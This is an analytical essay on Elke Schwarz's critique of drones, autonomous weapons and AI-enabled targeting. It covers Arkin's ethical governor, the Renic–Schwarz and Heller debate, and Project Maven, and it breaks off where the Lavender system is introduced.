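# Elke Schwarz on the ethics of military AI and autonomous weapons

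## Armed drones and the argument of "Death Machines"

Elke Schwarz is Professor of Political Theory at Queen Mary University of London and Vice-Chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a body of experts. She writes about the ethics of drones, autonomous weapons and military AI. In *Death Machines* (Manchester University Press, 2018), she argues at length that military technology changes how people in war think about killing, and so weakens their capacity to take responsibility for it. She thinks this damage goes beyond the risk of machines hitting the wrong people, which is the focus of much of the public debate on these weapons.

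An armed drone is an uncrewed aircraft that a pilot on the ground flies by remote control, and a person decides when it fires. The United States has used armed drones since 2001 to kill suspected militants in Afghanistan, Pakistan, Yemen and elsewhere. The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. AI-enabled targeting falls between these, with software that finds, ranks or proposes targets and a person who approves or rejects them.

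Military writers describe a person's role by its place in a "loop" of decision and attack. A human in the loop approves each attack, a human on the loop supervises and can stop it, and a human out of the loop plays no part after launch. The US Department of Defense, in a definition reproduced in *An operational perspective on the ethics of the use of autonomous weapons* (2023), also counts supervised weapons as autonomous if they can select and engage targets without further input. Naval mines that detect and attack submarines by sound have existed since the late 1970s. Schwarz leaves such simple autonomous weapons aside in *Engineering Moral Failure?*, her chapter in Bächle and Bareis (2025), *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, and focuses on weapons that use AI to work out who or what should count as a target.

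All these weapons fall under international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which requires fighters to distinguish combatants from civilians and forbids disproportionate harm to civilians. Critics of autonomous weapons also speak of a responsibility gap, where a machine causes a wrongful death and no person can fairly be held responsible.

### From Arendt to the drone

*Death Machines* begins with the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1906–1975) rather than with weapons. For Arendt, politics needs people who differ from one another, meet as equals and act without knowing how things will turn out. She thought modern societies had largely given this up in favour of managing their own survival efficiently. As Drone Wars' *Book Review* (2018) summarises the point, the pursuit of life for its own sake replaced questions about how and why to live.

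Politics of this kind, which manages biological life, is called "biopolitics". Most scholars take the idea from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, but Schwarz (2013) builds her version from Arendt in *The biopolitical condition*, the doctoral thesis in which she first worked out these themes. In her account, politics and technology take hold of bare biological life (*zoe* in Greek), and the concerns of biological life in turn take over politics.

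If politics is about keeping a body alive, a threat to society looks like a disease. Schwarz calls the resulting attitude a "will-to-health". Citizens come to let security experts decide what is good for them, much as patients defer to doctors and their instruments. She finds this attitude in how US administrations talked during the war on terror, when they spoke of "curing Afghanistan" and described terror as a cancer. John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser and later head of the CIA, praised drones as "essential" for their "surgical precision". A writer on TELOSscope, the Telos Press blog, also reads that phrase as biopolitical.

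The last step of the argument concerns drones. In *Prescription drones* (2016), Schwarz argues that this imagery presents a drone strike as a medicine that experts prescribe to treat or prevent political illness. A prescription is a technical matter that people outside the profession do not usually dispute. Targeted killing thus becomes, in her word, "adiaphorized", meaning that people no longer judge it morally at all. Signature strikes are the preventive kind, in which a drone crew attacks unidentified people because their behaviour fits a pattern that analysts associate with militants. Schwarz treats such strikes as a prime case of people handing judgement to machines. She adds that a society that kills to manage risk will never run out of reasons to kill, since better algorithms keep finding new risks.

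This is an interpretation, and much of the evidence for it is how officials talk. Politicians use metaphors to sell policies they have already chosen, so Brennan's surgical language does not show that he thought like a surgeon, still less that drone pilots did. But the account does explain why serious people describe an instrument for surveillance and killing as inherently ethical, an oddity that people in the debate had stopped noticing.

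### What the question of precision takes for granted

Defenders of armed drones usually argue that drones are more accurate than the alternatives and so kill fewer bystanders. Schwarz can accept this and still object that the comparison starts too late, after someone has decided that the targets should die and only the method is left to choose. In her view, the comparison takes the need to kill them for granted. She prefers to ask Arendt's question, "what are we doing?", and thinks that arguing only over whether a strike was lawful narrows the discussion in the same way.

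The comparison also depends on what people count. Archambault (2019), reviewing *Death Machines* in *International Affairs*, lists the harms that Schwarz says are left out: psychological injury, lost limbs, the ruin of symbolic property, and the effect on a community of having drones overhead. People count deaths instead because deaths are easy to count. Archambault also explains why Schwarz declines to write an ethics of each weapon in turn. Schwarz thinks that anyone who argues about the proper use of the drone as such has already accepted a politics that treats people as biological specimens to be secured and managed.

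That seems too strict. The American philosopher Michael Walzer writes within the just war tradition, the body of thought about when war and killing in war are permissible. In *Just & Unjust Targeted Killing & Drone Warfare*, Walzer (2016) holds that the constraints on targeted killing apply to drones just as they do to other weapons. He still reaches a conclusion close to hers. Drones are easy to use and carry little military risk or political cost, which tempts governments to use them more and to loosen the rules. He thinks the United States did loosen them, by presidential decision and without public debate. So a person can ask about a particular weapon in conventional terms and still ask whether the killing is justified. Schwarz could answer that we should expect public debate to be missing where people regard killing as a matter for specialists. Walzer's explanation is simpler, though,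 and needs no theory of biopolitics.

### Trolleys and collateral damage

Schwarz calls what replaces moral argument "ethics as technics", which is also the title of a chapter in the book. Her clearest illustration comes from a 1967 thought experiment by the Oxford philosopher Philippa Foot. A runaway tram is heading for five people who cannot leave the track, and Foot asked whether the driver may steer it onto another track, where it would kill one person. Later writers gave the choice to a bystander with a switch and added more variations to find out which details change the verdict.

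In *On the new demise of ethics*, a 2025 essay for the Nuffield Foundation, Schwarz treats the trolley problem as an early form of algorithmic reasoning. The options are fixed, someone is certain to die, and the reasoner only has to decide which death is justified. She sees similar reasoning in how armed forces estimate collateral damage, when planners work out how many civilians a strike might harm and whether the situation warrants that harm. This procedure makes objects of both the people who may die, who become data points, and whoever decides, who becomes a component that administers the calculation.

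She instead defines moral agency as the capacity both to have and to take moral responsibility in relation to other people. Taking responsibility requires room to reflect on one's own position and on theirs, and this reflection may well end without a correct answer.

Schwarz concedes that Foot never meant her puzzle as a formula, and that utilitarian calculation grew partly out of a concern for social reform. The case for calculation is stronger than this concession suggests, because the law requires commanders to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, which they cannot do without estimating both. Refusing to produce a number would make a commander more dangerous. Schwarz's wording leaves room for this, since she writes that numbers are not sufficient, not that they are out of place. The disagreement is then over whether commanders keep deliberating once they have an estimate.

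Schwarz worries more when the estimate goes straight into a machine. The Moral Machine, an online game from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked players whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill, and collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The researchers said they were surveying expectations, not determining what is right. In her 2021 article *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, Schwarz accepts this but expects others to mistake a popular preference for a moral conclusion, particularly given the project's name.

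### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has tried to write the ethics of war into software more literally than anyone else Schwarz discusses. His "ethical governor" is named after the device that kept steam engines within safe limits. It sits between the part of a robot's software that proposes an attack and the part that releases the weapon, and works in four steps.

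1. It converts sensor readings and mission data into plain statements, such as that the target is inside the permitted zone or that it is close to a cultural landmark.
2. It compares these with a list of prohibitions, which programmers have drawn from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, the orders that tell a force when it may fire. If one prohibition applies, the governor blocks the attack.
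3. It looks for an obligation. At least one rule of the mission must positively require the attack, because Arkin does not think permission alone is enough.
4. It searches through the available weapons and release points for the combination that will destroy the target with the least other damage, and checks the result against a table. In the prototype, a target of the lowest military importance justifies no collateral damage and one of the highest importance justifies even a high level. Arkin's team invented these values for the demonstration.

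The team ran the prototype in simulation. In one scenario a drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral. The cemetery counts as cultural property, so the governor blocks the attack. In another, an enemy convoy stands between a hospital, a full apartment building and a stationary taxi. The governor finds a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spares both buildings, and it allows the attack although the people in the taxi may die. The taxi is a better illustration of Schwarz's point than most of her own. The passengers appear in the procedure as an acceptable quantity, and nobody has to consider them in any other way. (A human pilot with the same table might, of course, do the same sum.)

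Arkin intends the system to keep people responsible. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) respond to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who had argued that nobody could justly be held responsible for the crimes of a fully autonomous weapon. They would make people accept responsibility openly before the mission. The operator reads an explanation of every rule that could require lethal force, ticks a box for each one, and must also read what ethicists concluded about similar past missions. The design excludes software that keeps learning during a mission, because an operator cannot predict what it will do. Arkin and colleagues admit that it would be naïve to expect these measures to solve every problem of responsibility.

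During the mission, the operator watches a screen. Schwarz describes a later version, designed by Arkin and Patrick Ulam, in which simple boxes show whether the governor grants or denies permission to fire. A "More Info" tab gives the reason for a refusal, such as damage to cultural property. The operator can overrule the refusal only with a second operator and a validation key. Arkin and colleagues reserve this power for humans because they follow Walzer's view that a leader who breaks the laws of war to prevent an imminent catastrophe must bear the guilt, and a robot cannot bear guilt.

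Schwarz names three errors that the governor could not flag. It might mistake a surrendering combatant for a legitimate target. It might misread an object, as an image-recognition program did when hackers led it to label a turtle a rifle. Or the people who set it up might have fixed the acceptable level of civilian harm too high. In each case the governor detects no violation, and the operator sees permission to fire. An operator with little time and little other knowledge of the scene will tend to trust the computer. Schwarz calls the operator's position a "moral crumple zone", a phrase from the researcher Madeleine Elish, because the human is there to absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs a collision.

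One of these errors damages Arkin's case more than the other two. His design contains a rule for surrender, under which a fighter who gives up becomes a non-combatant. The rule fails only if the sensors miss the surrender, and the turtle is also a recognition error. Arkin assumes accurate recognition from the start, and machines have become much better at it since he wrote. But better sensors would not catch an excessive limit on civilian harm, and a governor working perfectly would apply it. Of the three examples, only this one counts against ethics as code, and not merely against bad code. Schwarz is less persuasive when she treats the word "constraints" in the title of Arkin and Ulam's paper as a sign that they regarded ethics as an obstacle. To an engineer, a constraint is a condition that any solution has to meet.

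### Whom the machine protects

Arkin hoped that robots would spare civilians, but Schwarz's main opponents in *Engineering Moral Failure?* are later defenders of autonomous weapons who are more interested in protecting soldiers. Eric Riesen argued in 2022 that a commander with a good goal ought to choose means that do not expose subordinates to lethal, psychological or moral risk, unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means could not. The means must also not violate justice or make the world worse. He thinks that armed forces may have a duty to use autonomous weapons because they protect soldiers from trauma and guilt as well as physical harm. Massimiliano Cappuccio and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, arguing that only beings with a conscience can suffer moral trauma from killing and that reducing such trauma is an ethical imperative.

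Schwarz finds it peculiar that moral concern should end up treating the target's death as important chiefly for its effect on the person who kills. This is a fair criticism of Cappuccio's premises, but it is less fair to Riesen, whose conditions about justice and the state of the world presumably cover the people being attacked. Schwarz acknowledges those conditions and objects that Riesen leaves them vague. They are vague, but most people would be just as vague if they tried to state a moral principle in one sentence.

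Riesen also answers the responsibility gap with an idea from engineering, the tolerance level. A regulator sets the limits within which a system should work. The regulator or the engineer is responsible for what happens within those limits, and a user who goes outside them is responsible for that. Riesen accepts that some harms will remain for which nobody is to blame, because he thinks the benefits are large enough. Schwarz doubts that anyone is left with much responsibility when it is spread out in this way. Her example in Bächle and Bareis is Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian killed by a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona in 2018. The engineers had built in a braking delay for passengers' comfort and had not planned for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk, and the safety driver was not watching the road. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company.

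Her alternative draws on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. In his account, a moral agent does more than follow the accepted rules and reflects on them and on how they affect other people, above all when the agent's roles conflict. Modern organisations make this reflection hard, but MacIntyre holds that people who settle into a role that spares them from thinking share responsibility for having become diminished agents. This makes Schwarz's position sterner than it may first appear, because an operator who leaves everything to the screen is not simply a victim of the interface. It also fits awkwardly with her use of the responsibility gap, because if such people are responsible for their own diminishment, then somebody is answerable, and the difficulty is getting them to admit it.

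### Pilots, robots and rules

Archambault admired *Death Machines* but found it frustrating. More than half the book is a reading of Arendt, which he thought good enough to stand alone, and it turns to weapons late. He found few specifics about them and little about what the people who use them do. Schwarz moves between remotely piloted drones, robots that work alongside soldiers and fully autonomous weapons as if one argument covered them all. He wrote that the book deals "rather tangentially" with both ethics and violent technologies, the two halves of its subtitle. In her defence, he added that she was being consistent, since her target is the way of thinking that makes all these weapons seem justified.

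Consistency does not fully answer the objection. A drone pilot is in the loop: she sees the target, she can refuse to fire, and someone can ask her afterwards why she fired. With a fully autonomous weapon, there may be no such person at the moment of attack. If Schwarz's claim is that technology wears away moral judgement, this difference should matter a great deal. Only a close look at practice could show how much, and Schwarz's later work on the governor's interface supplies some of that detail.

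A military lawyer might object more plainly that people need rules most when their judgement fails. A frightened or vengeful soldier is in no state to reflect on human plurality, and a flat ban on shooting prisoners may be all that keeps them alive. Arkin's case for robots starts from these failures of judgement. He expects that robots may one day do better than humans in the confusion of battle, and points out that a robot does not need to shoot in self-defence, so it can risk being destroyed to protect civilians.

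Schwarz considers codes and laws part of military ethics but not the whole of it. She told the magazine Tank that laws of armed conflict exist because war consists in damaging bodies and property to impose one's will. She adds that ethical reasoning needs practice, and that soldiers who leave it to machines will lose the skill. None of this refutes Arkin's comparison. If a robot that followed the rules killed fewer civilians than a frightened platoon, the civilians would have reason to prefer the robot, even if using it weakened the army's moral reasoning.

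Her view better addresses who restrains the people who write the rules. Arkin and colleagues say that great responsibility will rest on the people who write the rules of engagement and those who translate them for the machine. When Walzer describes a president relaxing the rules for drone strikes without public debate, he is faulting the president's judgement rather than a soldier's. A governor on board those aircraft would have enforced the relaxed rules.

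## Autonomous weapons as systematic killing, and the dispute with Kevin Jon Heller

Like Arkin, many supporters of autonomous weapons think that machines could one day kill more lawfully than soldiers, because machines feel no fear or anger. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wrote that well-designed autonomous weapons could improve compliance with international humanitarian law. Supporters also argue that machines might see better than soldiers and so make fewer honest mistakes. By one 2018 estimate, close to half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan came from misidentification.

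Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, set out this case to attack it. Neil Renic is an ethicist at the University of New South Wales and, like Schwarz, a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They accept that soldiers often behave as badly as the argument's proponents assume. They object that people also kill calmly, by list and quota, and that a weapon without anger does nothing to prevent such killing and may encourage it.

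They call this systematic killing, meaning violence organised by classification, calculation and procedure, with responsibility spread across a system. They object when calculating, classifying and optimising for death displace everything else, and they think AI-enabled autonomous weapons inherently cause this. They do not object to every military system, since armies have always needed organisation and the laws of war are themselves standard rules.

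### Three cases of cold violence

Their earliest main case is the Second Boer War (1899–1902), which Britain fought against the Boer republics of southern Africa. They quote the historian Thomas Pakenham's account of how the British commander, Herbert Kitchener, flushed out guerrillas in drives "organised like a sporting shoot", with success measured by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. His troops also cleared the country of everything that could sustain the guerrillas, including women and children, regardless of what any individual had done.

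In the Nazi camps, each prisoner wore a coloured triangle that showed the guards his or her category, such as political prisoner, Jehovah's Witness, homosexual, criminal or Jew. Renic and Schwarz draw here on Arendt, who wrote that under the SS bestiality gave way to an "absolutely cold and systematic destruction of human bodies".

Vietnam is the case closest to the present. Robert McNamara, a Ford executive who became US defense secretary, believed that enough data would make war controllable. The US military measured progress by the body count, assuming that killing enough of the enemy would bring victory. Soldiers treated anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothes as a possible enemy, and a dead farmer could raise the count as much as a dead guerrilla. Wayne Smith, a US medic, remembered "a real incentivizing of death". Estimates of violent Vietnamese deaths range from 1.1 million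 to 3.8 million, and nobody knows how many were civilians.

Renic and Schwarz deny, more than once, that autonomous weapons are morally equivalent to genocide. They place systematic violence on a spectrum from the routine to the genocidal, with the US drone programme somewhere in between, and say that the extreme cases make the process easier to see.

### Kelman's three processes

Renic and Schwarz use the psychologist Herbert Kelman's 1973 work on mass violence to explain how ordinary people come to take part in it. Kelman thought hatred played a part, but he was more interested in what weakens people's usual inhibitions against killing, which he identified as authorisation, routinisation and dehumanisation.

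Authorisation occurs when a legitimate authority orders, encourages or quietly tolerates violence, and the people who carry it out leave the moral question to their superiors. Renic and Schwarz argue that the computer in an autonomous weapon takes the superior's role. Commanders and operators defer to it because it seems neutral and clever and they rarely understand how it reached its result. Psychologists call this habit automation bias. The parallel is loose, because Kelman's authorities could give orders and take the blame for them, and a computer can do neither. Deference also requires a person to be present, so the idea suits an operator on the loop, who has seconds to stop an attack, better than it suits a weapon that nobody is watching. With an unwatched weapon, only the commander can defer, by trusting the machine enough to launch it.

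Routinisation, in Kelman's sense, breaks killing into small tasks. Each person has fewer decisions to make and concentrates on doing the task well rather than on its purpose. The idea fits autonomous weapons well, because the people who build and use them have to divide up the work in advance. Some design the weapon's software, others set the conditions for an attack, and an operator launches it, so nobody has to confront the killing as a whole. Renic and Schwarz fear that this removes the moments at which someone might have objected.

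Dehumanisation strips victims of their human standing, so that moral rules no longer seem to cover them. Kelman thought it also happened to perpetrators, as obedience and routine stop them from acting on their own values. Renic and Schwarz apply both ideas, arguing that the target becomes a pattern in data and the operator becomes something like an .exe file, which runs when the system calls it. Their evidence about operators is thin. They cite a 2021 study of air-defence systems by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who found that operators may know too little to judge a target or abort an attack, but this is evidence of weak control rather than callousness. On drones, they admit in a note that dehumanisation operated mainly among policymakers, and that many accounts describe intimacy and psychological strain.

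### How a target is chosen

Renic and Schwarz locate the harm to human dignity in "the moral character of the targeting process", that is, in how a person becomes a target. They do not claim that death by machine is a worse death, because an autonomous drone and a piloted one can carry the same missile and leave the same burnt bodies.

As they describe it, engineers train an image-recognition system on many pictures with labels such as "enemy". The system treats each picture as an array of numbers for the colour and brightness of its pixels, and it learns which features go with each label. Given a new scene, it returns a category and a confidence percentage, and the weapon attacks once a value passes a threshold. A man may then die because data about him resemble data about other people, and his identity and intentions may have little to do with it.

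Renic and Schwarz's argument mixes a complaint about accuracy with one about standing. They write that autonomous weapons cannot recognise "the full range of factors" that make a person liable to attack. A much better system might recognise them, but Renic and Schwarz would still object to it, because even a machine that got every case right would have no conception of what a person is.

Paul Scharre, quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, calls the dignity objection "almost bizarre", since no tradition gives enemies a right to a dignified death. Renic and Schwarz can accept this, because they make no demands about the death itself. Artillery is a harder case for them. Gunners who shell a trench do not weigh the worth of anyone in it, and the law permits them to kill soldiers for being soldiers, awake or asleep. If it is an indignity to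 die as a member of a category, that indignity is common in ordinary war. Renic and Schwarz acknowledge that armies have always sorted enemies by signs such as uniforms, and they press their argument hardest for counterterrorism and fighting in cities, where uniforms are missing. The argument is strongest there, but that makes it narrower than their general claim that autonomous weapons necessarily dehumanise the people they target.

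### Arguing from the worst cases

Renic and Schwarz chose their three main cases because all of them ended in atrocity. Such cases can show how classification and routine help people do terrible things, but not how often this happens, because the sample omits the orderly armies that behaved better than disorderly ones. Prisoner-of-war status is also a classification, and it has saved many lives. Renic and Schwarz more or less grant this when they write that we value the laws of war because individual judgement has proved an insufficient check.

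It is also hard to tell what caused the killing. The Nazi state wanted to destroy people and Kitchener wanted to empty the countryside, and either might have found another procedure if the first had failed. Vietnam is better evidence, because the measure itself gave soldiers there a reason to kill people who were not the enemy. But many of those soldiers were also frightened and vengeful, so the case does not separate cold violence from hot violence.

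A fair test would compare more and less systematic units in the same war and under similar orders. Renic and Schwarz make no such comparison, and they suitably limit their conclusion to conditions that "might facilitate moral infraction". In their abstract they go further, claiming that autonomous violence "erodes the moral agency of those who kill", but the history supports the more modest claim.

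### Heller's case against the ideal soldier

Kevin Jon Heller is a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen and advises the Prosecutor of the International Criminal Court on war crimes. His long defence of autonomous weapons came out two weeks after *Crimes of Dispassion*, but Renic and Schwarz had already answered part of it from a circulating draft. Heller had written that autonomous weapons do not decide anything and merely execute rules that humans have programmed. Renic and Schwarz called this true but incomplete, because engineers also train these systems, which then do much of their calculation unsupervised.

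Heller (2023) argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that critics compare the machine with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and controls his anger. Decades of psychological research suggest that no such soldier exists. People under fire are tired and overloaded, they see what they expect to see, and training does little to correct this. He concludes that "humans are the problem, not the solution" when it comes to obeying the law.

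He also thinks the law requires less understanding than critics suppose, because it depends mostly on visible behaviour. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target whatever he is thinking. A soldier who wants to surrender remains a target until he shows it, for example by raising his hands or waving a white flag. A civilian who fires at troops or carries ammunition to the front line loses protection because of the act, whatever the motive. Machines are well suited to recognising uniforms, raised hands and rifles.

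Heller does admit exceptions. Human Rights Watch imagined a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. Heller accepts that a human would understand the scene better than a machine if the guns look real and nothing she shouts reveals that they are toys. He also accepts that machines will struggle to judge the military advantage of an attack, a judgment required by the rule against disproportionate harm.

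People still program and launch the weapons, so human error might just move to an earlier stage. Heller answered this objection in a later draft, which he announced in Opinio Juris' *Revised Version of My Killer Robots Article* (2023). He argues that programmers and commanders make their choices before the battle, with time to think, and so should choose better than a soldier in the middle of it. This is plausible for errors caused by panic and fatigue, but it does not address the cases in *Crimes of Dispassion*, where people with plenty of time made the worst decisions.

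### The reply and the rejoinder

Schwarz and Renic replied to Heller in 2024 in an online symposium of the *Harvard National Security Journal*, which had published his article. They deny that critics think soldiers are good. They argue that the laws of war assume fallible people who know what it means to kill, and that a machine cannot take such a person's place however well it performs. Heller had pointed out that armies already fire at areas without knowing who is there. Schwarz and Renic answer that a person who does this still understands what he is doing and can take responsibility for it.

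They then argue that the weapons would disappoint even if only results mattered. They borrow the management theorist Stafford Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does, and insist on comparing soldiers with autonomous weapons as the weapons actually behave. That is a fair demand, but their main example is Project Maven, a US targeting system in which a person still approves each target. Their criticism of Heller's accuracy figures is stronger. He had cited a Chinese company whose software sorted photographs of consumer goods with 94.78% accuracy. His "nearly 95%" for recognising weapons came from a company's promotional video for a product that finds concealed guns in places such as shopping malls.

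Heller, in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, conceded that people should take corporate claims "with a large grain of salt" and that states must not leave the legal review of weapons to the firms that sell them. He did not think this hurt his argument, because he had never asked for a fixed level of accuracy. Heller would let a state use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if the state shows that the weapon obeys the law there at least as well as soldiers would. He expects machines to pass that test fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in crowded cities. Trabucco and Heller (2022), in *Beyond the Ban*, had already called for comparing weapons and soldiers situation by situation.

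Heller also argued that his critics must choose between two positions. They can reject any comparison between humans and machines, but then they must oppose autonomous weapons even where these would kill fewer civilians. Or they can accept the comparison and predict that machines will do worse than humans, in which case they should change their minds when the evidence changes.

Schwarz and Renic seem to do both. They call the comparison unproductive, then argue that machines would fail it anyway. Lawyers often argue this way, and it is not inconsistent. But Heller can fairly ask what they would say if machines did better, and they do not answer. They could reply that death by machine is a serious wrong, but that saving enough lives would outweigh it. Robert Sparrow holds a similar view. This reply would avoid both sides of the dilemma, but they would have to say how many lives are enough.

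Heller makes the stronger legal argument. Schwarz and Renic accuse him of separating the letter of the law from its ethos, but they offer no case that his account gets wrong. He replies that frightened soldiers could not obey the law without simple, visible categories. Schwarz and Renic could have cited a rule that Heller himself quotes, which protects anyone who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as out of the fight. Those words seem to call for some judgement about the circumstances.

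Heller ends by saying that his position is falsifiable and theirs is not. But his position is harder to falsify than he suggests, because he predicts that machines will do better "one day" without giving a date by which the prediction could fail.

### What better machines would and would not settle

Better technology could answer many of the objections in the 2024 reply, such as poor training data, weapons that fail in unfamiliar conditions, and cameras that struggle with bad weather and odd angles. Some of these claims were already old when Schwarz and Renic made them. The reply relies on a 2020 survey for the problems of computer vision and a 2021 article for the effect of unfamiliar data. Heller took his company figures from a 2020 article, so both sides were arguing about an earlier generation of machines. Schwarz and Renic also wrote that AI is useful mainly for narrow tasks in closed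 environments. That is no longer true at the end of 2026, when general-purpose models do long and varied work, although this does not show that a weapon can tell a fighter from a civilian.

Evidence from the battlefield is still scarce. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes how a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years earlier. These were probably the first deaths of their kind. A Ukrainian drone maker said that AI had identified the targets and that "we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area. That description supports Heller's comparison with artillery but offers little basis for his hopes about precision. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that such weapons killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Without a count of attacks, nobody can use these incidents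 to calculate an error rate for autonomous weapons or compare it with that of soldiers.

In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm rose when the US military introduced AI into its targeting in Somalia, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. The military was using early AI targeting tools, not autonomous weapons, and the harm may have risen for other reasons. Still, the finding counts against assuming in advance that AI will reduce civilian harm.

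Even if the figures were trustworthy, no single percentage could describe how well a weapon performs. As *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* points out, a rifle that works in a laboratory may jam in a sandy desert, and a trained marine will get more out of it than a novice. A missile that homes in on the strongest radio source works exactly as designed when it hits a civilian transmitter. This counts equally against Heller's 94.78% and against the claim that autonomous weapons are unreliable in general.

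A weapon that recognised everything correctly would still attack whatever category its users had given it. A perfect detector of loose black clothing would have made the war in Vietnam worse. Article 36's *War criminality* (2022) makes the similar point that the algorithms in search engines and hiring software were not malfunctioning when they produced racist and sexist results.

Perfect accuracy would not bring back the possibility of mercy either. Heller retells a story from Walzer about British soldiers at Anzio, in Italy, who saw a German enjoying the spring weather in plain view and scared him off instead of shooting him. Their sergeant complained that the man could now tell his friends where the trenches were. Heller thinks the sergeant had a point, and adds that nearly 90% of soldiers shoot when the law allows it. Schwarz and Renic can accept that mercy is rare and still want someone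 there who is capable of it. But if that person makes more mistakes than a machine, civilians will suffer to preserve the chance of mercy towards soldiers, and it is not obvious that they should.

Their claim that these weapons damage the moral agency of the people who use them would also hold if the weapons were perfectly accurate. Unlike the argument from dignity, this claim could be supported or weakened by evidence. Researchers could study how commanders and operators reason before and after they work with autonomous weapons, but neither side cites such a study.

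### Error rates and volume

The argument about accuracy also tends to leave out how many attacks there will be. In a hypothetical example of this report's own, soldiers carry out 100 attacks, of which 10% are wrongful, or 10 attacks. Autonomous weapons carry out 1,000 attacks, of which 5% are wrongful, or 50 attacks. There are five times as many wrongful attacks even though the error rate is half as high. At the 5% rate, autonomous weapons exceed the soldiers' total of 10 wrongful attacks once they carry out more than 200 attacks.

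The machines in this example pass Heller's test because they obey the law better than soldiers in each attack, so a weapon can meet his standard and still do more wrong in total. There is some reason to expect more attacks. In 2021 the US general John Murray asked whether a human could make 100 separate decisions about an incoming swarm, and whether a human needed to be in the loop at all. Heller himself expects weapons that spare both soldiers and foreign civilians to make democracies more willing to go to war. He calls this the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons, though he thinks it applies to most modern weapons.

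None of this proves that autonomous weapons will cause more wrongful attacks. The tenfold increase and the lower error rate are both assumptions. The example counts attacks, not deaths, and leaves out what the 950 lawful attacks achieved. They might have shortened the war or replaced shelling that would have killed more people. Heller could also answer that commanders choose how many attacks to launch, so any excess is their fault, not the weapon's. That is true, but it makes his case depend on human restraint after all.

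## AI-enabled targeting and the weakening of human judgement

AI-enabled targeting should be the easier case for defenders of military AI, because it keeps a person at the point where Heller's argument needs one. Schwarz thinks that this person's approval may become a formality. There is some evidence on how far she is right, because US forces have used one such system against Iran and Israeli officers have described another in Gaza.

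Both systems sort data, such as drone video or phone records, by how closely it resembles earlier examples, much as the autonomous weapons in Renic and Schwarz's account do. Anything that passes a threshold chosen by people becomes a proposed target, which a person then approves or rejects.

### Maven and the 45 seconds

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. Google left the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data company, became the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the resulting program, which shows its information on one map. Computer-vision models search live video and satellite images and draw a yellow box around each possible target. The user selects a box, compares the available weapons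 by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result, all in the same program.

Schwarz takes Maven as evidence that people approve targets too fast. In *Gaza war*, an April 2024 article for The Conversation, she cites the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote that an operator using Maven could sign off on "as many as 80 targets in an hour of work", against 30 without it. That leaves 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes. Manson also quoted an army officer who was learning the system and described agreeing with it as "Accept. Accept, Accept".

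Eighty is the maximum the program makes possible, and the figure doesn't show how US forces usually work. A sign-off may confirm only that a yellow box contains a tank, leaving other people to decide whether to attack it.

CSIS holds that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". The best support for this is a remark by Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was the project's founding director, that people used to spend 97% of their time getting the data together and 3% analysing it. If software gathers the data, they could use the time saved to think, but Manson's figures suggest they could also use it to approve more targets. CSIS notes that users can validate the software's labels, but gives no error rates to show how well they do it.

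In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets. The total alone does not prove haste, because the time spent on each target depends on how many people were checking. Twenty people working round the clock could have given each one almost half an hour, and planners may have chosen many of the targets well before the war. Manson's account of the work before the final decision is more worrying. According to GZERO Media (2026), she reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models and 5,000 afterwards, and that people are losing the ability to cross-check the results.

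On the first day, a strike hit an elementary school in southern Iran and killed at least 175 people, most of them children. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites a New York Times report that an investigation had found the United States responsible. Nobody has confirmed that AI played a part, and NPR pointed to outdated intelligence as the probable cause. Outdated intelligence can cause mistakes even when targeting is slow, but checking whether the intelligence on a building is correct will usually take longer than 45 seconds. Jones and Kinsella (2026) argue that civilian deaths become inevitable when armed forces put speed before deliberation, and add that the US military has sidelined and fired lawyers who advise on targets.

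Schwarz told FRANCE 24, in remarks carried by Guardian Nigeria, that AI had brought a "radical acceleration" in identifying and attacking targets and that AI models have "25 to 50% reliability". The acceleration is well documented. The reliability range is too vague to be much use because reliability depends on the task. The range is also far below the rate Israeli officers reported for Lavender.

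### Lavender and the 20 seconds

In April 2024, the magazine +972 and its partner Local Call revealed Lavender, an AI system that proposed people as targets. They had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war in Gaza.

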